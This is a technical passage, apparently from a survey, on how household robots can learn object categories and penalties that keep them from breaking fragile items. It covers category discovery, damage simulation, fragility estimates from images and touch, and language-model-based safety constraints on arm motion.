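Clustering has the same weakness. If the robot has equal numbers of objects at these four points and looks for two clusters, k-means separates red from blue, because the gap in colour is 6 and the gap in shape is 5. If the colour values are halved, it separates vases from cushions. A classifier could learn from labels which axis to use, but if every labelled vase is blue and every labelled cushion is red, it would also need a few labelled red vases.

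A designer could choose the scale by hand if there were only two numbers. Learned vectors have hundreds, few of which correspond to a single property, and the encoder's training task determines their scales.

### Treating each cluster alike

*Object-Category Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early agent that discovers kinds of objects on its own and uses them to decide how to act. An existing network called SPACE divides each game image into a grid and finds at most one object near each cell. The system crops each object from the image, compresses the crop with principal component analysis (a standard way to describe data with fewer numbers), and groups the results into kinds with k-means. Empty background counts as one more kind.

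The agent has a second encoder, which learns to predict the kind of object in each cell while it learns from reward. This gives the agent another chance to detect objects that SPACE missed. The agent then adds information from related cells to each cell's vector and passes the result through a small network specific to that cell's kind. If the games contained vases and cushions, all the vases would share one network and all the cushions another. Finally, the agent combines the outputs by taking the largest value of each feature across cells.

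Giving each kind of object its own network would also keep learning errors within that kind. With a single *g*, wrongly penalizing a sliding rug can affect the penalties for other kinds of object. But each network would learn only from examples of its own kind, so it would have little to learn from if there were only two or three.

The first test was Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 possible achievements. After 25 million steps, the agent scored 12.31, compared with 4.22 and 3.94 for two earlier object-based agents. SPACE missed some of the game's objects because they rarely appeared in its training images, which were collected by an agent acting at random. A household robot that learned its kinds from such images might have no cluster for anything inside a closed cupboard.

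The second test was Hunter, a simpler game in which the agent gains a point for catching a cow or killing a zombie and loses one if a zombie catches it. An agent trained with one cow and one zombie did slightly better in a game with four of each than an agent trained directly on that larger game. The other methods made no significant progress on the larger game after training on smaller ones. When Yi and colleagues replaced the separate networks with a shared one, the agent almost completely failed to transfer from two of the three training settings.

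They also switched off one network at a time in a trained agent. Without the zombie network, the agent's average total reward fell from 8.27 to 1.17 in a game with four zombies, but only from 8.29 to 8.13 in a game with four cows. Without the cow network, the reward fell to 4.90 with cows but was 8.32 with zombies. A designer could test a cost function the same way, by switching off the network for vases and checking that only the penalties for vases disappear.

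These results concern new numbers and combinations of familiar objects. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test new instances, and that an agent would have to interact with an object that looks very different from others of its kind before it could infer which kind it belongs to. That interaction might cause the very harm a cost function is meant to prevent. The grouping step would also work poorly in a home because it clusters objects by their compressed pixels, and a red vase can differ more from a blue vase than from a red cushion on that measure.

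Some later object-based agents do not use a separate network for each kind of object. According to *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024), learned object vectors typically have the same form for every object and do not capture well how objects differ, while some earlier systems relied on human-defined classes. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) presents an agent that takes slots from a frozen encoder and combines them in a graph network, which predicts rewards and chooses actions.

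### Widening and narrowing a kind by demonstration

Devin and colleagues let the user control how broad a kind is. Their robot first uses a general-purpose network to propose boxes that might contain objects. A second network, trained to classify photographs, turns the contents of each box into a vector *f* of 256 numbers. The robot then learns a single vector *w* for the object that matters in a task, and gives each box a share of attention:

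$$\text{share of box } i = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot f_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,w \cdot f_j}}$$

The product *w* · *f* is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, so *w* works much like a prototype. The robot learns *w* by predicting how the arm moves in a few demonstrations. If the arm always moves towards the mug, attending to the mug gives the best predictions.

In the first experiment, a robot with an object-based policy learned to pour almonds from a bottle into a brown mug, and then poured successfully into mugs of other colours. A policy that learned from raw pixels, after pretraining on 2,000 labelled images of the brown mug, worked with that mug and one other brown mug but did not respond to the rest. The object-based policy had learned such a broad category of mug that the robot chose a pink mug over the brown one when all four mugs were on the table.

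Some users would want the robot to pour only into the brown mug. The researchers recorded six more demonstrations of pouring into it while the pink mug stood nearby. Attending to the pink mug no longer helped predict the arm's movement, so *w* shifted towards features that only the brown mug had. The share of pours into the correct mug rose from 50% to 100%. The robot also ignored a black-and-white mug that had not been in the new demonstrations.

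Adding demonstrations can also widen a kind. A robot that had learned to sweep up an orange ignored limes and lemons until the researchers added demonstrations with those fruits. It then swept up all three and ignored an apple, an apricot and a purple cup, but it mistook orange and green cups for fruit. The kind had unintentionally grown to include citrus-coloured objects with a round base.

An owner could adjust a penalty in the same way, by including a red vase among the objects to avoid, or by letting the robot knock over a plastic vase without correction. Fewer than 15 demonstrations per task is realistic for a home. But the tests were small, with eight pours per mug on a clear table and three on a cluttered one, and they were about which object the robot should use rather than which it should protect.

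The attention formula would also have to change before it could assign penalties. The attention shares always add up to 100%, so two identical vases get half each, and in a room without a vase some other object gets the attention. A cost function should instead apply a fixed cut-off to *w* · *f* for each object separately.

### The same objects can be sorted in several correct ways

In the household example, grouping by shape rather than colour was right only because the owner cared about breakage. Someone sorting laundry would want the cushions grouped by colour. *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduces Clevr-4, a set of computer-generated images for studying this problem, each containing one to ten objects. The images can be grouped by the objects' shape, texture, colour or number, and each property has ten possible values.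 The properties vary independently, so knowing an image's colour group gives no information about its shape group.

The researchers ran k-means on the vectors from ten pretrained encoders and compared the clusters with each of the four correct groupings. Random clusters would score about 10%. The table gives the results for four of the encoders.

| Encoder | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
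| DINOv2 (142 million images, no labels) | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Classifier trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.8% | 96.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| CLIP (400 million images with text) | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| MAE (learns to fill in hidden parts of images) | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten encoders favoured shape, and only MAE favoured colour. No encoder could have done well on all four groupings, since they are independent and a single set of clusters can't match them all.

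With DINOv2, the kind would probably include the red vase along with the blue glass vases, as the owner wants. It would probably also include the blue plastic vase but not the wine glass. With MAE, the kind might include the plastic vase and a blue cushion but not the red vase. Texture is the property most closely related to whether something breaks, since its values include metal and rubber, but no encoder scored more than 16% on it.

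The preference for shape contradicts an influential earlier finding that networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that many categories in the earlier test, such as boats and cars, have clear outlines but uninformative surfaces, which makes the estimates less reliable. Training data also matters. The agents that followed colour in the maze experiments by Langosco and colleagues learned from a narrow set of game images, whereas these encoders learned from large collections of photographs.

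A vector can encode a property even when clustering by that property scores low. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, took CLIP's vectors for Clevr-4, kept only the directions associated with colour, which they found from a language model's list of colour words, and also removed directions associated with shape. Accuracy on colour rose from 12.23% to 89.88% without any training. This is the reverse of the household example, because it shrinks the unwanted axes almost to nothing. The same treatment raised accuracy on texture only from 13.09% to 28.27%, so a designer who wants kinds based on material can't yet rely on rescaling these vectors.

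### Using labels to choose the grouping

An owner who labels a few objects gives the system evidence about which grouping she wants. The closest research problem is generalized category discovery, in which a system gets labels for some kinds and must sort everything else into those kinds or new ones. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a supermarket where only spaghetti and penne have labels. The system should infer that pasta shape matters and form groups for macaroni and fusilli, even though it could also sort the packets by colour.

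The method μGCD was tested on Clevr-4 with labelled images from five of the ten values of a property, leaving the other five to be discovered. It trains a classifier on its own predictions for the unlabelled images, using a slowly changing copy of the network to make those predictions more stable. It sorted 99.5% of the images correctly by colour, 94.9% by shape, 75.5% by count and 69.8% by texture. For texture, it was 99.0% accurate on the five labelled kinds but only 55.5% on the five new ones. *GET* (2024), which starts from CLIP instead of an untrained network and also uses information from text, reached 99.2% on the labelled textures and 85.5% on the new ones.

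A pretrained encoder can make grouping worse if it favours the wrong property. One method reached 96.7% on colour when it started from a small untrained network, but 87.4% when it started from DINOv2. Many systems learn from randomly recoloured copies of each image, which teaches them to ignore colour. Vaze and colleagues found that this substantially harmed grouping by colour, but it could help a designer who wants red and blue vases in the same kind.

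These experiments used about 2,100 labelled images for each property, far more than an owner would provide. With one labelled example per class, a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors identified shape 58.16% of the time and colour only 26.85%. With ten examples per class, accuracy rose to 89.47% for shape and 70.00% for colour. A few labels therefore produce much higher accuracy when the encoder already separates images mainly by the property the owner cares about.

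Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Open Ad-hoc Categorization with Contextualized Feature Learning*, adapt the vectors themselves using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled images. They leave CLIP unchanged but add a small set of learned inputs for each grouping, so the same photograph can get one vector for a person's action and another for their location. On photographs of people, the system got the action, location and mood all correct in 70% of cases, compared with 52% for a standard category discovery method and 43% for CLIP with a vocabulary from a language model. Their main example of a category is "things to sell at a garage sale", whose members look nothing alike. "Things that break when they fall" is a similar category, although they did not test it.

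Methods for sorting real photographs into kinds are still much better at known kinds than at some new ones. *Identifying Latent Concepts and Structures for Generalized Category Discovery* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes each image as a mixture of 12 or 16 learned parts, such as heads or limbs, before a standard method sorts it. The best version sorted 80.5% of known and 79.4% of new bird species correctly. For car models, the figures were 79.0% and 49.2%. When the system had to estimate the number of kinds, it found 177 of the 200 bird species, while an earlier method found 164. Finding too few kinds means that some have merged, and if that happened with household objects, a penalty for breaking vases might spread to metal jugs.

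### Objects that fit no known kind

Nearest-prototype rules, codebooks and ordinary classifiers all place every object in some kind, however poor the match. Classifiers are especially likely to assign objects to labelled kinds. Vaze and colleagues found that a category discovery model without the usual corrections assigned every image in a set of bird photographs to a labelled species, although half the species had no labels.

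The standard way of scoring category discovery can hide this error. It matches the system's groups to the true kinds to get the highest score, even when the labels already tie a group to a particular kind. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Mismapping in Generalized Category Discovery*, give an example with one known and one new kind. The system puts 46 objects of the new kind in the known group and 44 objects of the known kind in the new group, and gets only 12 right. The standard score swaps the two groups and counts 90 as correct. On a set of plant specimens, this kind of matching raised the reported accuracy on new kinds by as much as 25.63 points, but it made almost no difference on some sets with broader categories. The figures above for new birds, cars and textures may be too high because they use the standard score.

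A cost function can't move an object to a different kind after it has been grouped. If a robot classifies a porcelain figurine as a cushion, the figurine gets the cushions' penalty of zero. The robot therefore needs a way to classify an object as unknown. The simplest is to set a distance threshold and treat any object further than that from every prototype as unknown. In the household example with the colour axis at full size, the red vase was 5 units from the cushions and 6 from the vases, so a threshold of 4 would mark it as unknown instead of harmless. With the colour axis halved, it is 3 units from the vases, and the same threshold accepts it as a vase.

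A made-up example shows how the choice of threshold trades broken objects against needless detours. Of 100 new objects whose nearest known kind is harmless, 80 are sturdy and 20 are fragile. Of the sturdy ones, 40 lie within 1 unit of the nearest prototype, 24 between 1 and 2 units, 10 between 2 and 3, and 6 further away. The corresponding numbers for the fragile ones are 1, 3, 6 and 10. The robot avoids every object beyond the threshold and breaks every fragile object within it. The last two columns give the weighted total of these mistakes, with each broken object counting as 10 and each needless detour as 1 or 2, depending on the column.

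| Threshold | Fragile objects broken | Sturdy objects avoided | Total if a detour counts 1 | Total if a detour counts 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all unknown) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 56 | 72 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 106 | 112 |
| None | 20 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The best of these thresholds is 1 if detours carry a small penalty and 2 if they count double. Using no threshold is worst in both cases. A designer won't know the distances of objects the robot hasn't encountered, but she can estimate them by removing one known fragile kind at a time from the list of prototypes and measuring how far its members lie from the remaining prototypes.

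The threshold can differ between kinds. Wrongly grouping an object with the cushions can lead to breakage, while wrongly grouping one with the vases only causes a detour. A cautious designer would therefore set a smaller threshold for harmless kinds than for penalised ones.

An unknown object also needs a penalty. Beyond a threshold of 2, half of the 32 objects in the example are fragile, so the average cost of knocking one over is 5. With a default penalty of 5, the robot accepts any detour that costs less than 5. But with a budget of 15, it could knock over three unknown objects, and if all three were fragile, the true cost would be 30. A default of 10 prevents this, but the robot may then abandon tasks in a room full of unfamiliar but sturdy objects.

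The robot can also ask the owner about unknown objects. With a threshold of 1, there are 59 of them. If each question counts as 0.5, asking about all of them adds 29.5 to the total, and correct answers remove the 40 needless detours. The one broken object adds another 10, so the total is 39.5, compared with 50 for avoiding everything unknown.

Few owners would answer 59 questions. The robot could instead cluster the unknown objects, ask about one member of each cluster, and store the cluster's average as a new prototype with the penalty the owner gives. With 15 clusters, the total would fall to 17.5, and the questions would account for 7.5 of it. This reduction of 22 depends on each cluster containing only fragile or only sturdy objects. If the robot asks about a wooden bowl and its cluster also contains a glass one, it will treat the glass bowl as sturdy. Three broken objects from such mistakes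 would add 30 to the total, more than cancelling the reduction.

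## When harm does not follow the kind

A cluster that holds a wooden bowl and a glass bowl is well formed, since both objects are bowls. But a robot that penalises by kind would give them the same penalty, even if it recognised every bowl perfectly. Suppose nine in ten vases are glass and shatter when they fall, causing a harm of 10, while the tenth is plastic and survives. The single penalty with the smallest squared error is 9, which is slightly too low for the glass vases and far too high for the plastic one.

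Harm can vary within a kind because of an object's material, its present state, its relation to an owner or the way the robot handles it. The robot has to get the missing information from a different source in each case.

| Cause | Little or no harm | Serious harm | Where the robot could learn the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Plastic vase falls | Glass vase falls | Images, touch or a label |
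| Present state | Empty cup tips over | Full cup tips over | A fresh look each time |
| Relation to an owner | Copy breaks | Heirloom breaks | The owner |
| Handling | Loose grip on an egg | Tight grip on the same egg | Forces at the gripper |

Material rarely changes, so a robot that has identified a vase as plastic can store that fact, but a mug's state can change within minutes, while the robot is in the next room. A project page from Carnegie Mellon University contrasts lifting a rigid closed box with lifting an open container that has something in it. The arm may make the same movement both times, but only the second lift can cause a spill.

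An heirloom and its copy can have the same shape, weight and strength, and no camera or touch sensor will detect which one the owner's grandmother bought. The owner has to tell the robot, which then has to keep track of the heirloom even after someone rearranges the shelf. A designer normally wants a penalty to extend to similar objects, but here the heirloom's penalty should not extend to the copy.

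Whether handling damages an object depends as much on the action as on the object. *MIM-VLA* (2026) describes a robot that uses feedback from its gripper's motor to stop closing once it can hold an object without slipping. It grasped breakable objects from its training without damage in 50% of trials, but an unfamiliar raw egg in only 6 of 20. In *Exp-Force* (2026), the gripper finds the smallest force that holds an object by starting at 0.25 newtons and tightening until the object no longer slips when lifted. A robot that grips no harder than necessary doesn't need to know exactly how much force would crack an egg, but it could still knock the egg off the counter with its elbow.

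### A health value for each object

*OopsieVerse* adds damage to two existing robot simulators and computes it from each object's physical settings. Every tracked object starts with a health of 100, and 0 means complete destruction. An object can have several parts, each with its own health, and the object's health is the lowest of these. A teapot with a broken lid therefore counts as one broken teapot, which avoids counting the damage once for the lid and again for the teapot.

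For mechanical damage, the simulator supplies the contact forces on a part and the part's acceleration. The software splits each force into a component along the acceleration and a component at right angles to it. The first component, which is large in a knock or a fall, changes the part's motion. The second mostly squeezes or stretches the part. Adding up the sizes of these components over all contacts gives $F_\parallel$ and $F_\perp$, and the damage in one time step is

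$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp - E,\; 0)$$

The weights α and β set the contributions of knocks and squeezes to the load on the part. Damage begins only above the threshold *E* and grows at the rate Λ. Brittle parts have a low threshold and a high rate.

Suppose an arm strikes several objects with $F_\parallel = 35$ and $F_\perp = 10$. With the benchmark's own settings, the results are:

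| Object | α | β | Threshold *E* | Rate Λ | Load | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 | 40 | 2,500 |
| Vase | 1 | 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Coffee cup | 1 | 0.5 | 150 | 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Default settings | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 45 | 1.5 |

The same blow destroys the wine glass and the vase and leaves the coffee cup at full health. Damage also accumulates over time steps. Under a steady load of 32, the vase would lose 20 points per step and last five steps.

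The two weights make damage depend on how force is applied. A knock with a force of 50 puts a load of 50 on the vase, which is more than enough to destroy it, while a squeeze with the same force puts a load of 25 on it and does no damage. A box of crackers, with an α of 0.1, a β of 0.8, a threshold of 200 and a rate of 1, is more easily damaged by squeezing. A squeeze of 300 takes 40 points off its health, while a knock of 300 does no damage.

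The formulas for heat and liquid have the same form:

$$d_{\text{therm}} = \Lambda \max(T - T_{\text{hot}},\, 0) + \Lambda \max(T_{\text{cold}} - T,\, 0), \qquad d_{\text{fluid}} = \Lambda \max(c - C,\, 0)$$

Here *T* is the object's temperature and *c* is the number of liquid particles touching a part. Each formula has its own rate Λ. A laptop loses no points from −20 to 50 degrees, but at 70 degrees it loses 2 points per step, while a vase loses only 0.1. The laptop also loses no points for the first 20 liquid particles, but it loses 5 points per step for each further particle, so 30 particles reduce its points by 50 per step. Only one of the two simulators can model heat and liquids.

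An object's current state affects the penalty indirectly. A full cup needs no setting of its own, because spilled water lowers the health of whatever it lands on. But the published settings include liquid values only for the robot, a camera and the laptop, so water spilled on a table or a rug adds no penalty.

The training penalty does not depend on who owns the object. It adds up all damage points with one common weight, so 100 points of damage to a beer bottle count as much as 100 points to a laptop. An heirloom and a copy of it also get the same penalty for the same damage.

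People have to set all these numbers for each object or part, which the researchers list as a limitation. They think language models and vision-language models could do much of this work. For now, a new object doesn't automatically get settings fitted to it. If a user added a red glass vase and left it on the default values, it would lose 1.5 points from the blow that destroys the listed vase. The tables for heat and liquid have no default row. The researchers advise users to copy the settings of a similar listed object and adjust them. The entries have names such as "vase" and "plate", so the object's kind still serves as a starting point.

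### Finishing a task without damage

*OopsieVerse* tested whether the health values make robots safer. It recorded people steering a simulated robot through five tasks, with live health bars visible to them in half of the demonstrations. It then trained robots to imitate different selections of these demonstrations and ran each robot 30 times per task. A run counted as safe if the robot finished the task and every object stayed above 95 points.

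A robot trained on all the demonstrations finished wiping a countertop every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe. Across the five tasks, safety improved substantially when the researchers trained only on demonstrations made with health bars, or removed those in which any object's health fell below 95. The countertop figure is weak evidence about fragile objects, though, because the main danger in that task is the robot pressing too hard and damaging itself.

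Shelving a cereal box among bottles and a wine glass is closer to the vase problem. Adding the damage penalty to reinforcement learning raised safe completion from 13% to 33% on this task, and from 20% to 100% on moving a cup of water near a laptop. GR00T, a general robot model from Nvidia used without further training, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs but did so without damage in only 4%.

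The improvement carried over to a real robot arm. The researchers compared a robot trained on demonstrations made without health bars with one trained on the damage-filtered set. Each shelved a box and poured water, with 10 trials per task. Real objects have no health bar, so the researchers judged safety by what they could observe. Unsafe behaviour, such as toppling a fragile bottle or spilling water on a laptop, fell from 75% to 15%, while task completion went from 70% to 75%.

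A property-based penalty can therefore change what a robot does once someone supplies suitable numbers. These experiments didn't test whether a robot could work out those numbers for an unlisted object.

### Judging fragility from images

*Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Gao, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhysObjects, an early dataset for this purpose, built from photographs of household objects. Three crowd workers labelled each example. For fragility, they chose which of two objects would break more easily.

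The researchers then trained the vision-language model InstructBLIP on these comparisons. They asked it whether an object was fragile, used the log ratio of its probabilities for "yes" and "no" as a fragility score, and fitted these scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model.

The test used new objects of kinds that appeared in training. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model only the name of each object's kind.

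| Property | Most common answer | Name of the kind only | Image, before training | Image, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragility | 64.9% | 64.9% | 78.4% | 94.6% |
| Material | 37.1% | 73.9% | 67.1% | 84.6% |
| Contents | 39.5% | 50.9% | 35.1% | 83.3% |
| Whether a container is sealed | 80.6% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 87.1% |
| Whether it can carry liquid | 56.3% | 92.2% | 59.4% | 87.5% |

Predicting fragility from an object's name did no better than always giving the most common answer. The name beat the image for predicting whether a container can carry liquid, which follows from its kind. An object's contents and whether it is sealed are part of its current state, and an image is more useful for predicting both once the model has learned the relevant visual cues.

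The table understates how informative an object's kind is, because Gao and colleagues deliberately tested on cases where knowing the kind was unlikely to give the answer. They had already labelled 417,000 easier examples automatically, mostly by marking every object of one kind as more fragile than every object of another. The labels also record people's judgements from photographs, so both the crowd workers and the model would mislabel a plastic wine glass that looks like crystal.

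Later tests of general-purpose models without special training gave much lower scores. In *PAC Bench*, Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake (2025) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about objects. GPT-4.1 judged hardness correctly in 27.8% of web photographs and 64.2% of images from a humanoid robot. On whether an object was sealed, it was right for 91.0% of the web photographs but only 43.8% of the robot's images. Some of this variation may come from the test, since GPT-4.1 also got the colour right in only 13.8% of the web photographs, an implausibly low score for a model that can interpret images.

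*NewtPhys* (Cavada, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 vision-language models on simulated collisions between scanned household objects placed in real scenes. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would score 25%. The models identified materials 42.6% of the time on average, but scored between 23.6% and 34.0% on quantities such as density and stiffness. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 did best overall but showed a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses. The benchmark's correct answers are partly estimates, because the researchers inferred the objects' physical properties from their appearance and descriptions.

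*NewtPhys* reports that the models tended to answer from what they had learned about objects from text rather than from the image. A few even improved when the researchers covered the relevant part of the image. This matters more for penalties than the averages do, because a model that works this way would call a plastic vase glass on the grounds that most vases are glass. Its answer would add no information beyond the object's kind.

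### What touch adds

Glass and clear plastic can look alike but feel different. The survey *Vision-Based Tactile Intelligence for Robotics* (2026) lists systems that recognise materials by touch and one that estimates the firmness of cherry tomatoes without damaging them. *TacReasoner* (2026) includes a task of identifying fake objects by touch. That could help distinguish wax fruit from real fruit, but not an heirloom from a copy made of the same material.

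*Robotic Perception with a Large Tactile-Vision-Language Model for Physical Property Inference* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's hardness ratings for 35 household objects with instrument measurements. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly, was 0.501 when the model used both images and touch, and 0.307 when it used images alone. An earlier model that used only touch did no better than images alone.

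Even a perfect estimate of hardness wouldn't be enough to tell whether an object is fragile. The rating scale in that study puts wood and a ceramic plate in the same band, though only the plate shatters.

New materials are harder still. In *RCT*, He, Färber and Calandra (2026) had a robot press touch sensors into 122 materials and trained a model to match each touch image to a description. Each press gave about 16 nearly identical images. When they split the images at random, so training and test images came from the same presses, the model found a suitable description 80.0% of the time. This fell to 62.3% on new presses of familiar materials and to 20.4% on unfamiliar materials (25.1% averaged over three choices of unfamiliar materials).

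Using the same touch data, a simple classifier put 49.8% of unfamiliar materials in the correct one of seven categories, such as metal or paper. Always choosing the largest category would have scored 22%. At telling hard materials from soft ones, the classifier did worse than always giving the more common answer. It seems to generalize to new materials better for broad category than for hardness. Touch also requires contact, which could damage a fragile object.

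### The kind as a first guess

With estimates this unreliable, a designer has good reason to keep kinds. Most vases do break, and a robot that knows this starts with a better guess than one that has only a poor reading of the material. The robot can then correct the guess with whatever evidence it has:

$$C_i = v_i \sum_{m} P(m \mid k_i, x_i)\, D(m, s_i, F_i), \qquad P(m \mid k_i, x_i) \propto P(m \mid k_i)\, P(x_i \mid m)$$

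For object *i*, $k_i$ is the kind, $x_i$ is the evidence from images and touch, and *m* is a possible material. *D* is the health the object would lose, given its material, its present state $s_i$ and the forces $F_i$ on it. The owner's value $v_i$ converts lost health into a penalty. A value of 0.1 gives a destroyed vase a penalty of 10, and an heirloom might have a value of 1. The proportionality assumes that, for a given material, the evidence does not depend on the kind.

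Suppose that 90% of vases are glass and 10% are plastic, and that the robot sees a dull surface with a moulding seam, which is six times as likely on a plastic vase as on a glass one. The weights are 0.9 × 1 for glass and 0.1 × 6 for plastic, so the chance of glass falls to 60%. If a blow would destroy a glass vase, with a penalty of 10, and leave a plastic one unharmed, the expected penalty is 6. If the robot then touches the vase lightly and gets a result that is ten times as likely with plastic as with glass, the chance of glass falls to 13% and the expected penalty to 1.3.

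The formula also covers the wine glass, even if the robot has no kind for wine glasses. The robot can start from the share of all household objects that are glass, say 20%. If glass objects are 36 times as likely as other objects to look like the wine glass, the chance that it is glass rises to 90% and the penalty rises to 9.

There is experimental support for combining a first guess with later evidence, though not yet for fragility. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, had a robot push a T-shaped block with a hidden imbalance. GPT-5 estimated the block's centre of mass from pictures, and a second model estimated it from the block's movements. The robot weighted each estimate by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

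$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta_1/\sigma_1^2 + \theta_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2}$$

From the pictures, GPT-5 estimated the centre of mass at 4.0 cm, with an uncertainty of 1.4 cm. The true value was 6.1 cm. If pushing gave an estimate of 6.5 cm with an uncertainty of 0.7 cm, the combined estimate would be 6.0 cm. In the harder of two set-ups, the robot succeeded in 5% of trials using the pictures alone, 14% using pushing alone, 57% using both, and 90% when given the true value. In the easier set-up, it succeeded in 92% using the pictures alone.

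The robot could push the block repeatedly and learn from each push, but it can't find a vase's breaking point that way. Wang and colleagues expect the first guess to matter more in tasks where a single contact decides the outcome, and a single knock can break a vase.

Their averaging formula would be dangerous for materials, however. For the vase that is 60% likely to be glass, using the benchmark's vase settings for glass and its coffee cup settings for plastic gives an average threshold of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 150 = 78. A robot that averages thresholds first would predict no damage from a load of 40, although there is a 60% chance that the vase shatters. The robot has to compute the damage for each material and then average the results.

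*PhysGS* (Chopra, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the possible materials separate in this way. GPT-5 names the material of each part of an object from several viewpoints and gives its confidence each time, and the system adds up the confidences for each material. Suppose glass and plastic each start with 1 point. If GPT-5 names glass in three views, with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and plastic in one, with 0.6, the totals are 3.4 and 1.6, which gives glass a 68% share. The system predicts a separate range of values for each material and weights the ranges by these shares. It reduced errors in estimated hardness by up to 61.2% compared with earlier methods, but the researchers didn't test fragility.

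The correction works only if the evidence is about the individual object, not just its kind. If a vision-language model reports a 90% chance of glass merely because it has recognised a vase, and the robot combines this with its own 90% for vases, the result is nearly 99% because the robot has counted the same fact twice. Bringing the estimate down to even odds would then take evidence 81 times as likely on plastic as on glass, instead of nine times. The robot can likewise count one mistake several times when it combines four views of the same vase.

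A wrong first guess is more harmful for some kinds than others. For vases, it leads to detours around plastic ones. But suppose that 95% of a household's Christmas ornaments are plastic, and the robot sees one whose surface is six times as likely on glass as on plastic. The chance that it is glass is still only 24%, and the penalty is 2.4, so the robot will risk the ornament to avoid a detour that costs 3. A designer who can't get better evidence could deliberately overstate the share of glass in such kinds. Setting it to 20% would raise the penalty to 6, but would also cause more detours around plastic ornaments.

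## Taking kinds and hazards from language and vision-language models

A robot that starts from the guess that 90% of vases are glass needs a source for that figure. Breaking enough vases to estimate it is impractical, but language models are trained on a great deal of text about what breaks, spills and burns. The robot can detect and name the objects around it and ask a language model which ones are fragile or hazardous, and in which relations to each other. A program then turns the answers into penalties or limits on the robot's motion.

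This method doesn't require examples of broken objects. The robot can assign a penalty to a wine glass it has never encountered as soon as it names it, provided that both the name and the model's answer about the glass's hazards are correct.

### From camera images to a limit on motion

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a system for a robot arm. It takes 50 to 200 images of a scene with a depth camera. A segmentation model outlines the objects, and the system merges the outlines from different views into one point cloud per object. CLIP then compares each object with a fixed list of category names and assigns the closest name.

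The language model GPT-4o receives a description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one other object. The system asks it about three types of constraint:

| Constraint | Answer for a cup of water near a laptop | Effect on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial relation | Unsafe above the laptop | The gripper must stay out of the space above the laptop |
| Caution of movement | Caution near the laptop | The gripper approaches that space more slowly |
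| Orientation | Constrained rotation | Tilting the cup adds a penalty |

There are 12 possible spatial relations, including "under" and "around". The system asks about each relation several times and uses the majority answer.

To turn "above the laptop" into a region, the system copies the laptop's point cloud and moves the copy straight up, beyond the arm's reach. It then fits a smooth shape, called a superquadric, around both, which gives a column standing on the laptop. In a simple case, the shape comes from the function

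$$g(x,y,z) = \left|\frac{x}{a_x}\right|^{p} + \left|\frac{y}{a_y}\right|^{p} + \left|\frac{z}{a_z}\right|^{p}$$

Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the gripper's distances from the centre of the column, $a_x$, $a_y$ and $a_z$ are half the column's width, depth and height, and *p* controls how square the corners are. The function is below 1 inside the column and above 1 outside. With *p* = 10, it is about 0.001 when the gripper is at mid-height and halfway from the centre to one side, and about 6.2 when the gripper moves out to 1.2 times the half-width. For a better fit, the system uses separate columns for the keyboard and the screen.

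The column excludes the cup at every height the arm can reach but allows it just beside the laptop. It does not account for splashes, and neither does Bobu and colleagues' version of "above" based on overlapping outlines.

A safety filter keeps the gripper outside the column. Let *h* = *g* − 1, so that *h* is zero at the boundary. The filter requires

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a function that is zero at the boundary and grows with *h*. In one demonstration, α was *h*² normally and *h*²/4 with caution. When *h* is 2, it can fall by at most 4 per second normally and 1 per second with caution. At the boundary it can't fall at all. The filter ran 45 times per second, each time choosing the joint speeds closest to the command that kept within every limit. Tilting is only a weighted penalty, since another hard limit could leave the arm with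 no permitted movement.

Brunke and colleagues tested the filter while a person steered the arm, with five runs for each combination of scene and held object. For five of the eight combinations, the table gives the share of time the arm violated at least one constraint.

| Scene and held object | No filter | Filter without semantic constraints | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
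| Books, cup of water | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65.2% | 51.3% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The zero violations show that the arm obeyed its constraints, but not that the constraints were right, because GPT-4o also supplied the constraints that the researchers used to count violations. If GPT-4o had overlooked a hazard, the arm could have caused harm without a recorded violation.

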